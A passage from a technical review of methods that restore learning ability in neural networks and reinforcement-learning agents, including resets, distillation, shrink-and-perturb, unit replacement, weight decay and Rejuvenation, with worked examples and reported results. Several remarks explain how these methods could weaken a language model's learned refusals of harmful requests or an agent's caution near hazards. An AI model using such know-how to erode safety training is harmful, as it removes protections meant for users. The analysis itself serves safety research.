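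Training continues in every layer after a reset, so the features can still change, but networks seem to replace useless features and keep mediocre ones. Igl and colleagues trained networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, measured how useful the resulting features were for the correct data, and then trained the same networks on the correct data. Features that supported only about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, while features that supported about 60% led to clearly lower final accuracy.

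After the reward changes, an agent's features are more likely to be mediocre than useless, because the agent still has to recognize keys and doors. Resetting deeper layers would remove more of the mediocre features, but when Nikishin and colleagues reset SPR's whole network, its performance dropped noticeably. They suggest that much of what an Atari agent learns is stored in its features.

### Copying the old values into a new network

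Some agents have no buffer to relearn from. Igl and colleagues proposed a method for them called Iterated Relearning, or ITER. At intervals, a new "student" network learns to imitate the current "teacher" network and then takes its place. The student minimizes

L = α_π L_π + α_V L_V + L_PG + λ L_TD

L_π and L_V measure how far the student's action probabilities and values are from the teacher's. L_PG and L_TD are the ordinary losses for learning from reward. The weights α_π and α_V fall steadily to 0 during the handover.

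In a test on images, students trained on their poorly generalizing teachers' answers instead of the true labels did as well on new images as networks trained on clean data from the start. ITER also improved PPO's performance on mazes and video games. It works because the teacher's outputs on familiar data are usually good even when its features are not. This does not hold for an entrenched value, because the output itself is wrong.

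How much of the old value carries over depends on the other losses. Suppose the teacher is stuck at 10 for the door and 9 for the key, while fresh data show that the door is empty. Let w = α_V / (α_V + λ) be the imitation loss's share of the total weight on the student's values. If the student settles at the point where the two losses balance, it values the door at 10w and the key at

9w(2 − w)

Igl and colleagues started α_V at 0.5. If λ is also 0.5, the student's value for the key starts at 6.75, falls below the coin's value of 3 about 78% of the way through the handover, and reaches 0 at the end. If the student were trained only by imitation, its value for the key would end at 9.

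Copying outputs can therefore preserve an outdated value that a plain reset would discard, unless the student also learns from current rewards for long enough. Even copying answers to unrelated questions left a trace of political preferences in the smaller language models described earlier.

Ahn and colleagues also combine resetting with distillation in a method called Reset & Distill. They report that it overcomes the harm that learning one task does to learning the next, while reducing forgetting. They use distillation to keep the skills from earlier tasks, but someone trying to remove a value would have to choose what to distill.

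### Resetting a language model toward its starting point

A random reset would destroy much of what a language model learned in pretraining, and developers seldom have a buffer from which to restore it cheaply. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, instead move some of the weights back toward the model they started from:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_init

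Here θ denotes the current weights and θ_init the starting weights. By default α is 0.5, so each reset moves the weights halfway back to their starting values.

They first tested for primacy bias with a version of heavy priming. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one small batch 200 times using DPO, then trained it normally on the remaining data. Its mathematics scores did not recover. The result resembles what Nikishin and colleagues found in SAC, but it could be explained either by a loss of plasticity or by later training that was too short to undo the 200 updates.

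The Reset Replay method trains on each batch of prompts three times. Before each update, the model writes five responses per prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. The share of prompts that use responses from the original dataset instead falls from five sixths to a half over the three rounds. The program then resets the weights and trains with a mixture of DPO and supervised fine-tuning, giving more weight to supervised fine-tuning each round.

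On six mathematics tests, the Llama model averaged 28.35% with Reset Replay and DPO, 27.2% with repeated rounds of DPO and 26.05% with ordinary DPO. These averages are noisy, since one problem on one of the tests is worth 3.3 points. The resets account for only part of the gain. Without them (α = 1), the model scored 41.7% instead of 43.0% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 36.1% instead of 37.9% on harder competition problems. Ten rounds per batch made the model worse even with resets.

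The share of inactive units rose from 7% to 59% in 200 steps of ordinary training, but only to 17% with Reset Replay. This suggests the resets protect the network.

Resetting a model toward its starting weights affects an outdated value differently depending on when the model learned it. If the model learned it during the current fine-tuning, each reset partly undoes it. If the starting model already had it, each reset partly restores it, and training has to remove it again. That would hinder a developer trying to correct an old value but help one trying to preserve the starting model's refusal of harmful requests. Resetting an Atari agent's last layer removes what the layer stored whether the agent learned it early or late, so it can't preserve early learning while undoing later learning.

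### Forgetting what the agent should avoid

A reset removes useful values along with outdated ones, so performance can collapse afterwards. A simulated robot that falls over for a few thousand steps only wastes time, but a similar collapse in a real vehicle could hurt someone. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that these collapses can be undesirable, and suggest training the new networks on the replay buffer before the agent acts.

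Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, measured the danger in three Safety Gym environments, where a simulated robot performs a task and incurs a cost for entering hazardous areas. The agent has a second critic, the cost critic, that predicts these costs. Plain resets slightly improved its task performance but sharply increased its costs during training. The researchers explain that the agent loses all its knowledge of which states to avoid, so it keeps visiting them until the cost critic has relearned enough.

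Relearning from the buffer works only if the buffer contains the relevant experience. DrQ keeps its latest 100,000 transitions, so if it had avoided a hazard for longer than that, its buffer would hold no record of the danger. After a reset, it would have to learn about the hazard by running into it again. Well-learned avoidance is especially vulnerable because an agent that reliably avoids a hazard collects little recent evidence of the danger.

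Resetting can occasionally help an agent that has stopped exploring. If the agent settled for the coin before someone put a reward behind the door, a reset erases that preference, so the agent may try the door again. In this case the reset corrects a value by leading the agent to collect evidence it lacked, and the old network may still have been able to learn.

### Keeping a trained network in control

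Kim and colleagues reduce the danger with an ensemble, a group of agents that share a buffer and take turns being reset. Each agent proposes an action. The critic of the agent that has gone longest without a reset then estimates the value Q of each proposal, and the program picks proposal k with probability proportional to

exp(Q_k / α)

where a smaller α favors the highest-valued action more strongly. A newly reset agent usually proposes bad actions, so the program rarely picks them. On humanoid-run, a plain reset sent the score back to its starting level, while the ensemble hardly dropped. For the safety tasks, they also made actions with high predicted costs less likely. The ensemble then did better on the tasks than plain resets, at much lower cost.

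The safeguard gives the oldest critic the most influence. If that critic still values the key at 9, it will favor whichever agent proposes fetching it, even if a newer agent has learned that the door is empty. This can continue until every agent trained before the change has been reset.

*AltNet* uses two networks, one of which acts while the other trains on a shared buffer. At fixed intervals, the acting network is reset and the other takes over, so a reset network always trains before it acts. With one update per step, the networks swap every 100,000 steps. After the second swap following a reward change, the acting network has trained only since the change, though the buffer may still hold the old rewards.

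Across four simulated movement tasks at two replay ratios, AltNet's average return over training was 38% higher than with ordinary SAC, 12% higher than with plain resets and 6% higher than with the ensemble. Its lead over the ensemble is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap in six of the eight comparisons. Cutting the replay buffer from a million transitions to 400,000 made AltNet worse, and so did stopping the resets after 400,000 steps.

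AltNet also works without a buffer, with the inactive network learning from the same fresh experience as the active one. In a 10-million-step test with PPO on a simulated ant, it reached nearly twice PPO's return, while plain resets made performance collapse repeatedly. AltNet should suit revaluation well, because a new network never trains on the old reward or copies the old network's values, but the active network still has to visit the door.

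Resetting individual units instead of whole layers can also destabilize an agent. In McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah's (2026) *Calibrated Partial Resets*, a simulated ant had to cope with a new level of friction every 20 million steps for 400 million steps. Methods that fully reset little-used units often led to lasting collapses. The alternative moves each unit's incoming weights part of the way toward new random values:

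w ← (1 − r)w + rξ

Here ξ is a fresh random weight, and r is larger for units that receive smaller gradients. This method was the only one tested that avoided collapse in all 15 runs.

However, the method might do little to an outdated value directly. Once the door is empty, the critic's error on the key should produce large gradients in the units that store the key's value, and the method changes those units least. It would mainly refresh the idle units, so ordinary training would still have to lower that value.

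## Shrink-and-perturb and other ways to restore plasticity

A reset restores a network's ability to learn by discarding what it has learned. Gentler methods keep most of what the network computes so that its performance doesn't collapse. But a method that preserves a critic's outputs also preserves the outdated ones, such as its value of 9 for the key. Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2024, and researchers first tested them on small networks. Two studies from 2026 apply related ideas to language models.

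### Continuing from old weights

Shrink-and-perturb began as a fix for a problem with updating models on new data. A company that receives data every day would like to continue training yesterday's model instead of starting again, but Ash and Adams (2019) showed in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* that this tends to produce worse models. They trained an 18-layer image network on half of CIFAR-10 and then on the whole set. It fitted its training images as well as a network trained on the whole set from the start, but it classified only 74.4% of new images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the other network. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the accuracies were 35.0% and 41.4%.

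The first half of the data was a random sample of the same images, so it was not misleading, and the network kept training on it in the second phase. Even a few passes through that first half did some damage. Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes that closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch. The networks that did well this way ended up with weights barely related to their starting weights, so they seem to have succeeded by forgetting the first phase.

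Shrink-and-perturb changes every weight θ once, before training continues on the enlarged dataset:

θ ← λθ + p

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a small random number drawn separately for each weight. Ash and Adams tested the method by giving a network 1,000 more images at a time. With λ = 0.6, the network did as well as one retrained from scratch at every round, and it trained much faster.

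They attribute the success of shrink-and-perturb to more balanced gradients. An already trained network makes small errors on familiar images and large ones on new images, so the new images dominate its updates. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about all images, which raises the gradients from familiar ones too. Adding noise without shrinking was a poor substitute. In one comparison, the largest amount of noise brought accuracy to 54.4%, close to a fresh network's 55.2%, but training took 165 minutes instead of 34. Shrinking only the last layer did not close the gap with a fresh network either.

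Dohare and colleagues later applied a mild version of shrink-and-perturb at every update. It kept networks learning through thousands of pairs of ImageNet classes. When a network had to learn 100 classes in stages, it reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it. Lyle and colleagues cite 2023 work by Schwarzer and colleagues as an example of using shrink-and-perturb on changing tasks in reinforcement learning. The partial resets that McCutcheon and colleagues used on their simulated ant are also a form of shrink-and-perturb, with a separate shrinking factor for each unit.

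### What shrinking does to a preference

Shrinking has a simple effect on a network of ReLU units with no constants added to their inputs. If k is positive, a ReLU that receives k times its usual input gives k times its usual output:

max(0, kz) = k × max(0, z)

Now multiply every weight in the network by k. The first layer's outputs become k times as large. The second layer receives inputs k times as large and multiplies them by weights k times as large, so its outputs grow by k². After L layers,

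f(x; kθ) = k^L × f(x; θ)

Suppose the critic has three layers and k is 0.5. All its outputs are then multiplied by 0.125, so the key's value falls from 9 to 1.125 and the coin's from 3 to 0.375. The agent still prefers the key, as it would for any positive k. Ash and Adams prove that shrinking also leaves a classifier's top choice unchanged.

Whether the preference is now easier to change depends on what the agent trains on. Suppose the door is empty and the values change as in the table-based example, with a step size of 0.1. If the agent updates only the door and the key, the switch to the coin still takes 23 visits, because the door's, key's and coin's values have all shrunk by the same factor. If it also trains once per visit on a stored record of the coin, whose true value is still 3, then after n visits the key's value is 0.9^n × (1.125 + n/8) and the coin's is 3 − 2.625 × 0.9^n.

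| Visits since shrinking | Key's stored value | Coin's stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 1.28 |

The agent switches after 4 visits instead of 23. Most of the change comes from the coin regaining its value rather than the key losing its own. The programmer must also shrink the target network, or its old value of 10 for the door will pull the key's value back up.

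If the stored records still contain a reward of 10 behind the door, training returns the values to 9 and 3, and the key's value stays higher throughout.

Shrinking has a stronger effect on a network that turns its outputs into probabilities, as an actor or a language model does. Scores of 9 and 3 give odds of about 400 to 1 in favor of the key. After shrinking, the scores differ by only 0.75, so the odds are about 2 to 1. This could help with GRPO's inability to learn from a group of identical answers. In groups of eight answers, the chance that the coin never appears falls from 98% to about 5%. But shrinking weakens preferences worth keeping just as much. A model that refused a harmful request 400 times for each time it complied would now comply about one time in three, until further training restored the refusals.

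Real networks follow the formula only roughly. Many have added constants, and Ash and Adams found that a ReLU network with them kept its accuracy until λ fell below 0.6. Normalization layers cause larger departures from the formula. Halving the weights of a normalized layer leaves its output the same but makes its effective learning rate four times as high under plain gradient descent, or twice as high under Adam. If a simple network normalizes its signals just before an ordinary last layer, only the shrinking of that layer affects the output. Halving the weights then turns scores of 9 and 3 into 4.5 and 1.5, which leaves odds of about 20 to 1.

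The noise can reverse a preference, and shrinking makes this more likely by narrowing the gap between the two values. If the noise typically shifts that gap by 0.5, it reverses a gap of 0.75 about 7% of the time and a gap of 6 almost never. But the noise is random, so it is as likely to reverse a good preference as an outdated one of the same strength.

### Replacing idle units

Other methods change only the units that contribute little. Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation keeps a running score u for each unit:

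u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. At intervals the program picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, so the unit has no effect on the output until training changes them. Its score also starts at 0, so the program protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one experiment, the program replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

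That was enough to remove the loss of plasticity on the 100 image classes. When Dohare and colleagues combined the method with a small weight penalty, the simulated ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps under constant friction, where ordinary PPO had collapsed.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a similar method called ReDo. It finds units whose average output is at most a small fraction of their layer's average, usually a tenth, and replaces them in the same way. If it replaces only completely inactive units, the network's output does not change. In tests on 17 Atari games, using DQN with one update per step (four times the usual replay ratio), ReDo did better than either periodic resets or weight decay.

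These methods should leave an outdated value almost unchanged. Sokar and colleagues found that removing dormant units during training did not affect an agent's performance, so these units were storing little that the agent used. The units that produce the key's value of 9 are active whenever the agent considers the key, so they score highly and the program leaves them unchanged. The score measures how much a unit affects the output, whether or not the output is right.

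Values the agent rarely uses are more at risk. If a unit responds only near a hazard the agent reliably avoids, the unit's score falls to 1% of its old level after about 460 updates without a response. Replacing the unit could then remove part of the agent's caution. These experiments did not test this directly, but it follows from the scoring rule.

### Pulling the weights back

In 2023, Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a method related to weight decay that pulls the weights toward their initial values instead of toward 0, reasoning that the network could learn well from there.

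A simplified case shows what such a pull does to a value. Suppose the critic stores the key's value as a single number v that started at 0, and its training target is t. Training with a penalty of strength μ minimizes

(v − t)² + μv²

The best v is t/(1 + μ). With μ = 0.1, a target of 9 gives 8.2 and a target of 3 gives 2.7, so the agent keeps its preference as long as the data support it. If the agent stops receiving data about the key, only the penalty remains and v drifts toward 0. This kind of penalty can therefore remove an outdated value without contrary evidence, which most other methods in this section cannot do, but it would also remove the fear of a rarely met hazard. In a real network, many values share the same weights, so data about other things may keep an unsupported value from decaying.

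In a 2024 study of the separate causes of plasticity loss, Lyle and colleagues found that combining layer normalization with a small weight penalty was the most reliable remedy on a range of changing image tasks. Networks with both often became more accurate over 20 successive tasks. Dohare and colleagues had found that normalization alone made plasticity loss worse. The results are compatible because, with normalization, growing weights reduce the effective learning rate, and the penalty stops the weights from growing.

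Penalties are harder to use in reinforcement learning. Lyle and colleagues found that penalties interfered with learning on Atari games, so they used normalization alone, which brought modest gains. With only a weight penalty, the weights of the network controlling the simulated ant became too small for the agent to consistently choose good actions. Continual shrinking keeps the differences between action scores small, so the agent chooses poor actions almost as often as good ones.

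### Different units and different targets

Some remedies change the network's design before training starts. In *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024) start by observing that a purely linear model does not lose its ability to learn new tasks. For tasks whose error function has a single well-defined minimum, they prove that, with enough training on each task, the remaining error has a limit that does not depend on what the model learned before. In their experiments, deep ReLU networks soon became better than linear networks at memorizing random labels, but later fell behind.

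A linear model can compute very little, so they looked for a compromise. They feed each weighted sum z to two units, one that outputs sin(z) and one that outputs cos(z). For any z, at least one of the two curves is close to a straight line, so some of the signal always passes through almost linearly. Replacing ReLUs with these pairs greatly improved learning on changing versions of three standard image datasets. Sine units alone still lost plasticity. Abbas and colleagues used a similar pairing in the units that let Rainbow relearn its Atari games.

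Large target values can damage plasticity, so Lyle and colleagues also changed how the critic represents its predictions. Instead of a single number, their critic predicted probabilities over a grid of possible values. When a value falls between two grid points, the target splits the probability between them, with more on the nearer one. In a simple test where an agent earned a reward for naming an image correctly, this fully removed the harm from large values.

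The programmer makes both changes before the agent has learned anything, so neither erases or weakens a stored value. They can make a later correction faster, but they don't help an agent that has already lost plasticity unless the programmer trains a new network.

### Adding a fresh network to the old one

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* describes a way to give a trained agent new weights without changing what it does. The programmer freezes the last layers of the network, h with weights θ, and makes two identical copies of a new randomly initialized set of layers, with weights θ₁ and θ₂. The output becomes

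h(x; θ) + h(x; θ₁) − h(x; θ₂)

Training changes only θ₁ and the earlier layers. At first θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, so the two new terms cancel and the agent behaves exactly as before.

In a test on 57 Atari games, plasticity injection scored 20% higher overall than other ways of restoring plasticity during training. Researchers can also use it to check whether lost plasticity is why an agent stopped improving. In Phoenix, it doubled the final score of a DQN agent that had stopped improving. In Assault, it made no difference because the agent's problem was exploration rather than its network. The agent had reached a stage of the game that required an action it had never needed before.

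For the key, the frozen layers would keep producing a value of 9, so the new layers would have to learn a correction of −9. The old value would remain in the network and would return if a programmer later reset the new layers.

This also makes the method useful for testing entrenchment. It creates a network with fresh trainable layers that holds exactly the old values, so the network could serve as the fresh copy in the experiment proposed earlier without being trained first. The experiment would then test only the last layers, because the injection does not replace the earlier ones.

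### Raising the effective learning rate

In 2025 work on grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing, Lyle and colleagues used the learning rate to restore plasticity. They rescaled the weights to their original size after each update so that weight growth couldn't slow learning. They then raised the learning rate and lowered it again, either on a schedule or when a detector registered a sudden rise in the network's error.

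They tested this on the warm-starting problem by training networks on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 and then on the full set. With the method, all three groups reached the same accuracy on new images. Removing either the rescaling or the detector made the results worse.

Raising the learning rate repeatedly gave mixed results on Atari games. When the agent made one update for every four steps, this beat both resets and a constant rate, but did no better than lowering the rate once. With more updates per step, the increases helped in several games and made learning unstable in others, including Seaquest. Stopping the increases after 40 million frames and then keeping the rate low gave much more consistent gains. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the increase has to be temporary, because the network needs small steps to settle on accurate predictions.

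A higher learning rate is the most direct way to reduce the 229 visits that the agent in the first example needed with a step size of 0.01. But the detector responds to a rise in the total error, and one empty door among thousands of situations might not raise the error enough to trigger it. A large replay buffer would make the change even harder to detect. Faster learning also overwrites everything faster, including values that the current data contradict by chance.

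### Weight decay during pretraining

Developers of language models can act earlier, by training a model so that it adapts well later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying only the strength of weight decay. They trained most of the models on 20 tokens per parameter and one group of OLMo-2 models on 140. They then fine-tuned the models on six datasets of reasoning problems, five of questions about language and everyday knowledge, and one of safety examples.

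The usual strength is 0.1. For reasoning after fine-tuning, the best strength of those tried was higher in every group:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for predicting text | Best decay for later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
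| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last group, the model with a weight decay of 0.1 predicted text best, with an error of 2.609 against 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0. But the other two did noticeably better after fine-tuning, so a developer who picks a model by how well it predicts text can end up with one that adapts less well. Stronger decay kept its advantage when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate in pretraining, and when they varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning.

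The effect of weight decay also depends on the learning rate. At 0.0004, the peak rate in their standard OLMo-2 runs, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 17,000 updates with a decay of 0.1 and in about 1,700 with a decay of 1.0. The shorter OLMo-2 runs lasted about 14,000 updates and the longer ones about 100,000, which may partly explain why longer runs needed less decay.

Han and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Models with stronger decay represented text in a way that let a simple linear classifier identify its topic or mood more accurately. Their attention layers, which decide which earlier words matter for each prediction, were simpler. The models also overfitted the pretraining text less. Han and colleagues stress that these are correlations, although the effect of weight decay itself comes from a controlled comparison.

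The gains come with drawbacks in some models. On questions about language and everyday knowledge, before any fine-tuning, the longest-trained OLMo-2 models scored 61% with a decay of 0.1, 60% with 0.3 and 56% with 1.0. Higher decay did not lower the scores of the models with 20 tokens per parameter. Some of the more adaptable models also kept less of their earlier ability after fine-tuning.

*Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) measures plasticity by performance after fine-tuning, so it cannot separate a model that learns faster from one that starts with more useful features. The tasks also teach new skills rather than reverse a preference the model already has. Even in the safety examples, which come closest, the model learned to refuse harmful requests for the first time. Han and colleagues did not test whether a more adaptable model also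 loses its refusals more easily when fine-tuned on harmful examples, though this seems likely. They also leave open whether the benefit extends to much larger models or to those trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

### Repairing an over-trained language model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, studied models that imitate their training examples so well that reinforcement learning can barely improve them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions for either 2 passes through the data (moderate) or 32 (excessive), then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, using groups of eight answers.

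Before reinforcement learning, the over-trained model solved slightly more problems on one test than the moderate model, 15.8% against 15.2%. But it usually gave nearly all the probability to a single next word. Its average entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the moderate model. Extra attempts at a problem also helped it less. During reinforcement learning, its gradients were larger, but its weights moved less and its scores rose less.

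A lack of variety among answers probably explains part of this, since GRPO learns only from differences between them. It cannot explain everything, because groups of identical answers would produce small gradients, not large ones. Liu and colleagues also point to sharper curvature, which would make a given step size less effective.

Their remedy, Rejuvenation, has two steps. The first averages the over-trained weights with those of the base model, the model as it was before supervised fine-tuning:

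θ_fuse = αθ_over + (1 − α)θ_base

They set α to 0.5. The second step finds the words where over-training sharpened the model's probabilities most, estimates which units contribute most to the chosen word, and resets about the top 1% of units for each word to their base values.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and three tests of other knowledge. The overall score is the average of the two groups. DFT is an existing variant of supervised fine-tuning designed to limit overconfidence.

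| Starting model | Overall, before RL | Overall, after RL | Mathematics, after RL | Other knowledge, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately trained | 9.1 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Over-trained | 10.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| DFT | 8.5 | 15.2 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| Over-trained, then Rejuvenation | 5.4 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 15.3 |

Rejuvenation restored the improvement lost to over-training. Most of the gain came from the averaging, which reached a score of 17.0 by itself. Rejuvenation also raised the moderately trained model's final score from 17.0 to 17.6, but lowered its mathematics score from 20.0 to 18.9.

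The evidence is weaker on Qwen3-8B, a model trained to use tools. Rejuvenation scored 77.0 on a simulated shop's customer-service tasks, compared with 70.3 for the over-trained model and 78.3 for the moderately trained one. On airline tasks it scored 17.5, below the over-trained model's 19.9. Its overall average was 53.9, compared with the moderate model's 53.8. The claim that rejuvenation exceeds the moderate model on both kinds of task does not match these scores.

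Both steps move weights toward the base model, so Rejuvenation should affect values much as Liu, Wang and colleagues' partial resets do, weakening what supervised fine-tuning added and bringing back what the model learned in pretraining. The second step is unusual because it targets the units behind the model's most confident answers, while continual backpropagation and ReDo protect the most active units. Rejuvenation is therefore the most likely of these methods to directly weaken a strong outdated preference. It would also weaken a firm refusal if the model had learned it from the same examples. The overall score fell from 10.0 to 5.4 before reinforcement learning began, which indicates how much useful behavior the method removes and training must restore. The method also needs a copy of the base model.

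### Why the data still has to change

None of these methods adds any information about the door. If half the door openings in the replay buffer still have a reward of 10, even an agent with a fully plastic network would learn to keep fetching the key. The same would happen after a full reset, and raising the learning rate would only make it happen sooner. Exposure Therapy has the same limitation, since it helps only if the data mixed in early match what will be true later.

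The data must also connect the end to the means. Some table-based planners failed the LoCA test because that connection was missing, so restoring plasticity would not have helped them.

In the comparison below, "old value" means the key's value of 9 after the treatment and before any new training. A full reset is included for reference.

| Method | Does it restore learning? | Does it leave the old value in place? | What does it cost the values worth keeping? |
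|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink-and-perturb | Usually, in image networks | Yes, in weaker form; noise may change the order | Weakens all preferences until training restores them |
| Replacing idle units | Yes, in image networks and several RL agents | Yes | Little, except for rarely used values such as caution near hazards |
| Weight penalties with normalization | Mostly prevents the loss; strong penalties hurt RL agents | Yes, but values without supporting data may fade | The same fading affects good values |
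| Sine and cosine units | Prevents the loss on image tasks | Does not act on it, since the choice comes before training | None directly |
| Plasticity injection | Yes, where lost plasticity was the problem | Yes, exactly | Almost nothing at first |
| Raising the learning rate | Yes on images; mixed in Atari games | Yes, until new training changes it | Everything changes faster, and training can become unstable |
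| Stronger weight decay in pretraining | Better fine-tuning in models up to 4 billion parameters | Not aimed at single values | Some general ability in the longest-trained models |
| Rejuvenation | Yes, after excessive supervised fine-tuning | Weakens it if fine-tuning taught it; may restore it if pretraining did | Nearly halved the score before RL |
| Full reset | Yes | No, but the agent relearns it from uncorrected data | Removes them all until the agent relearns them |
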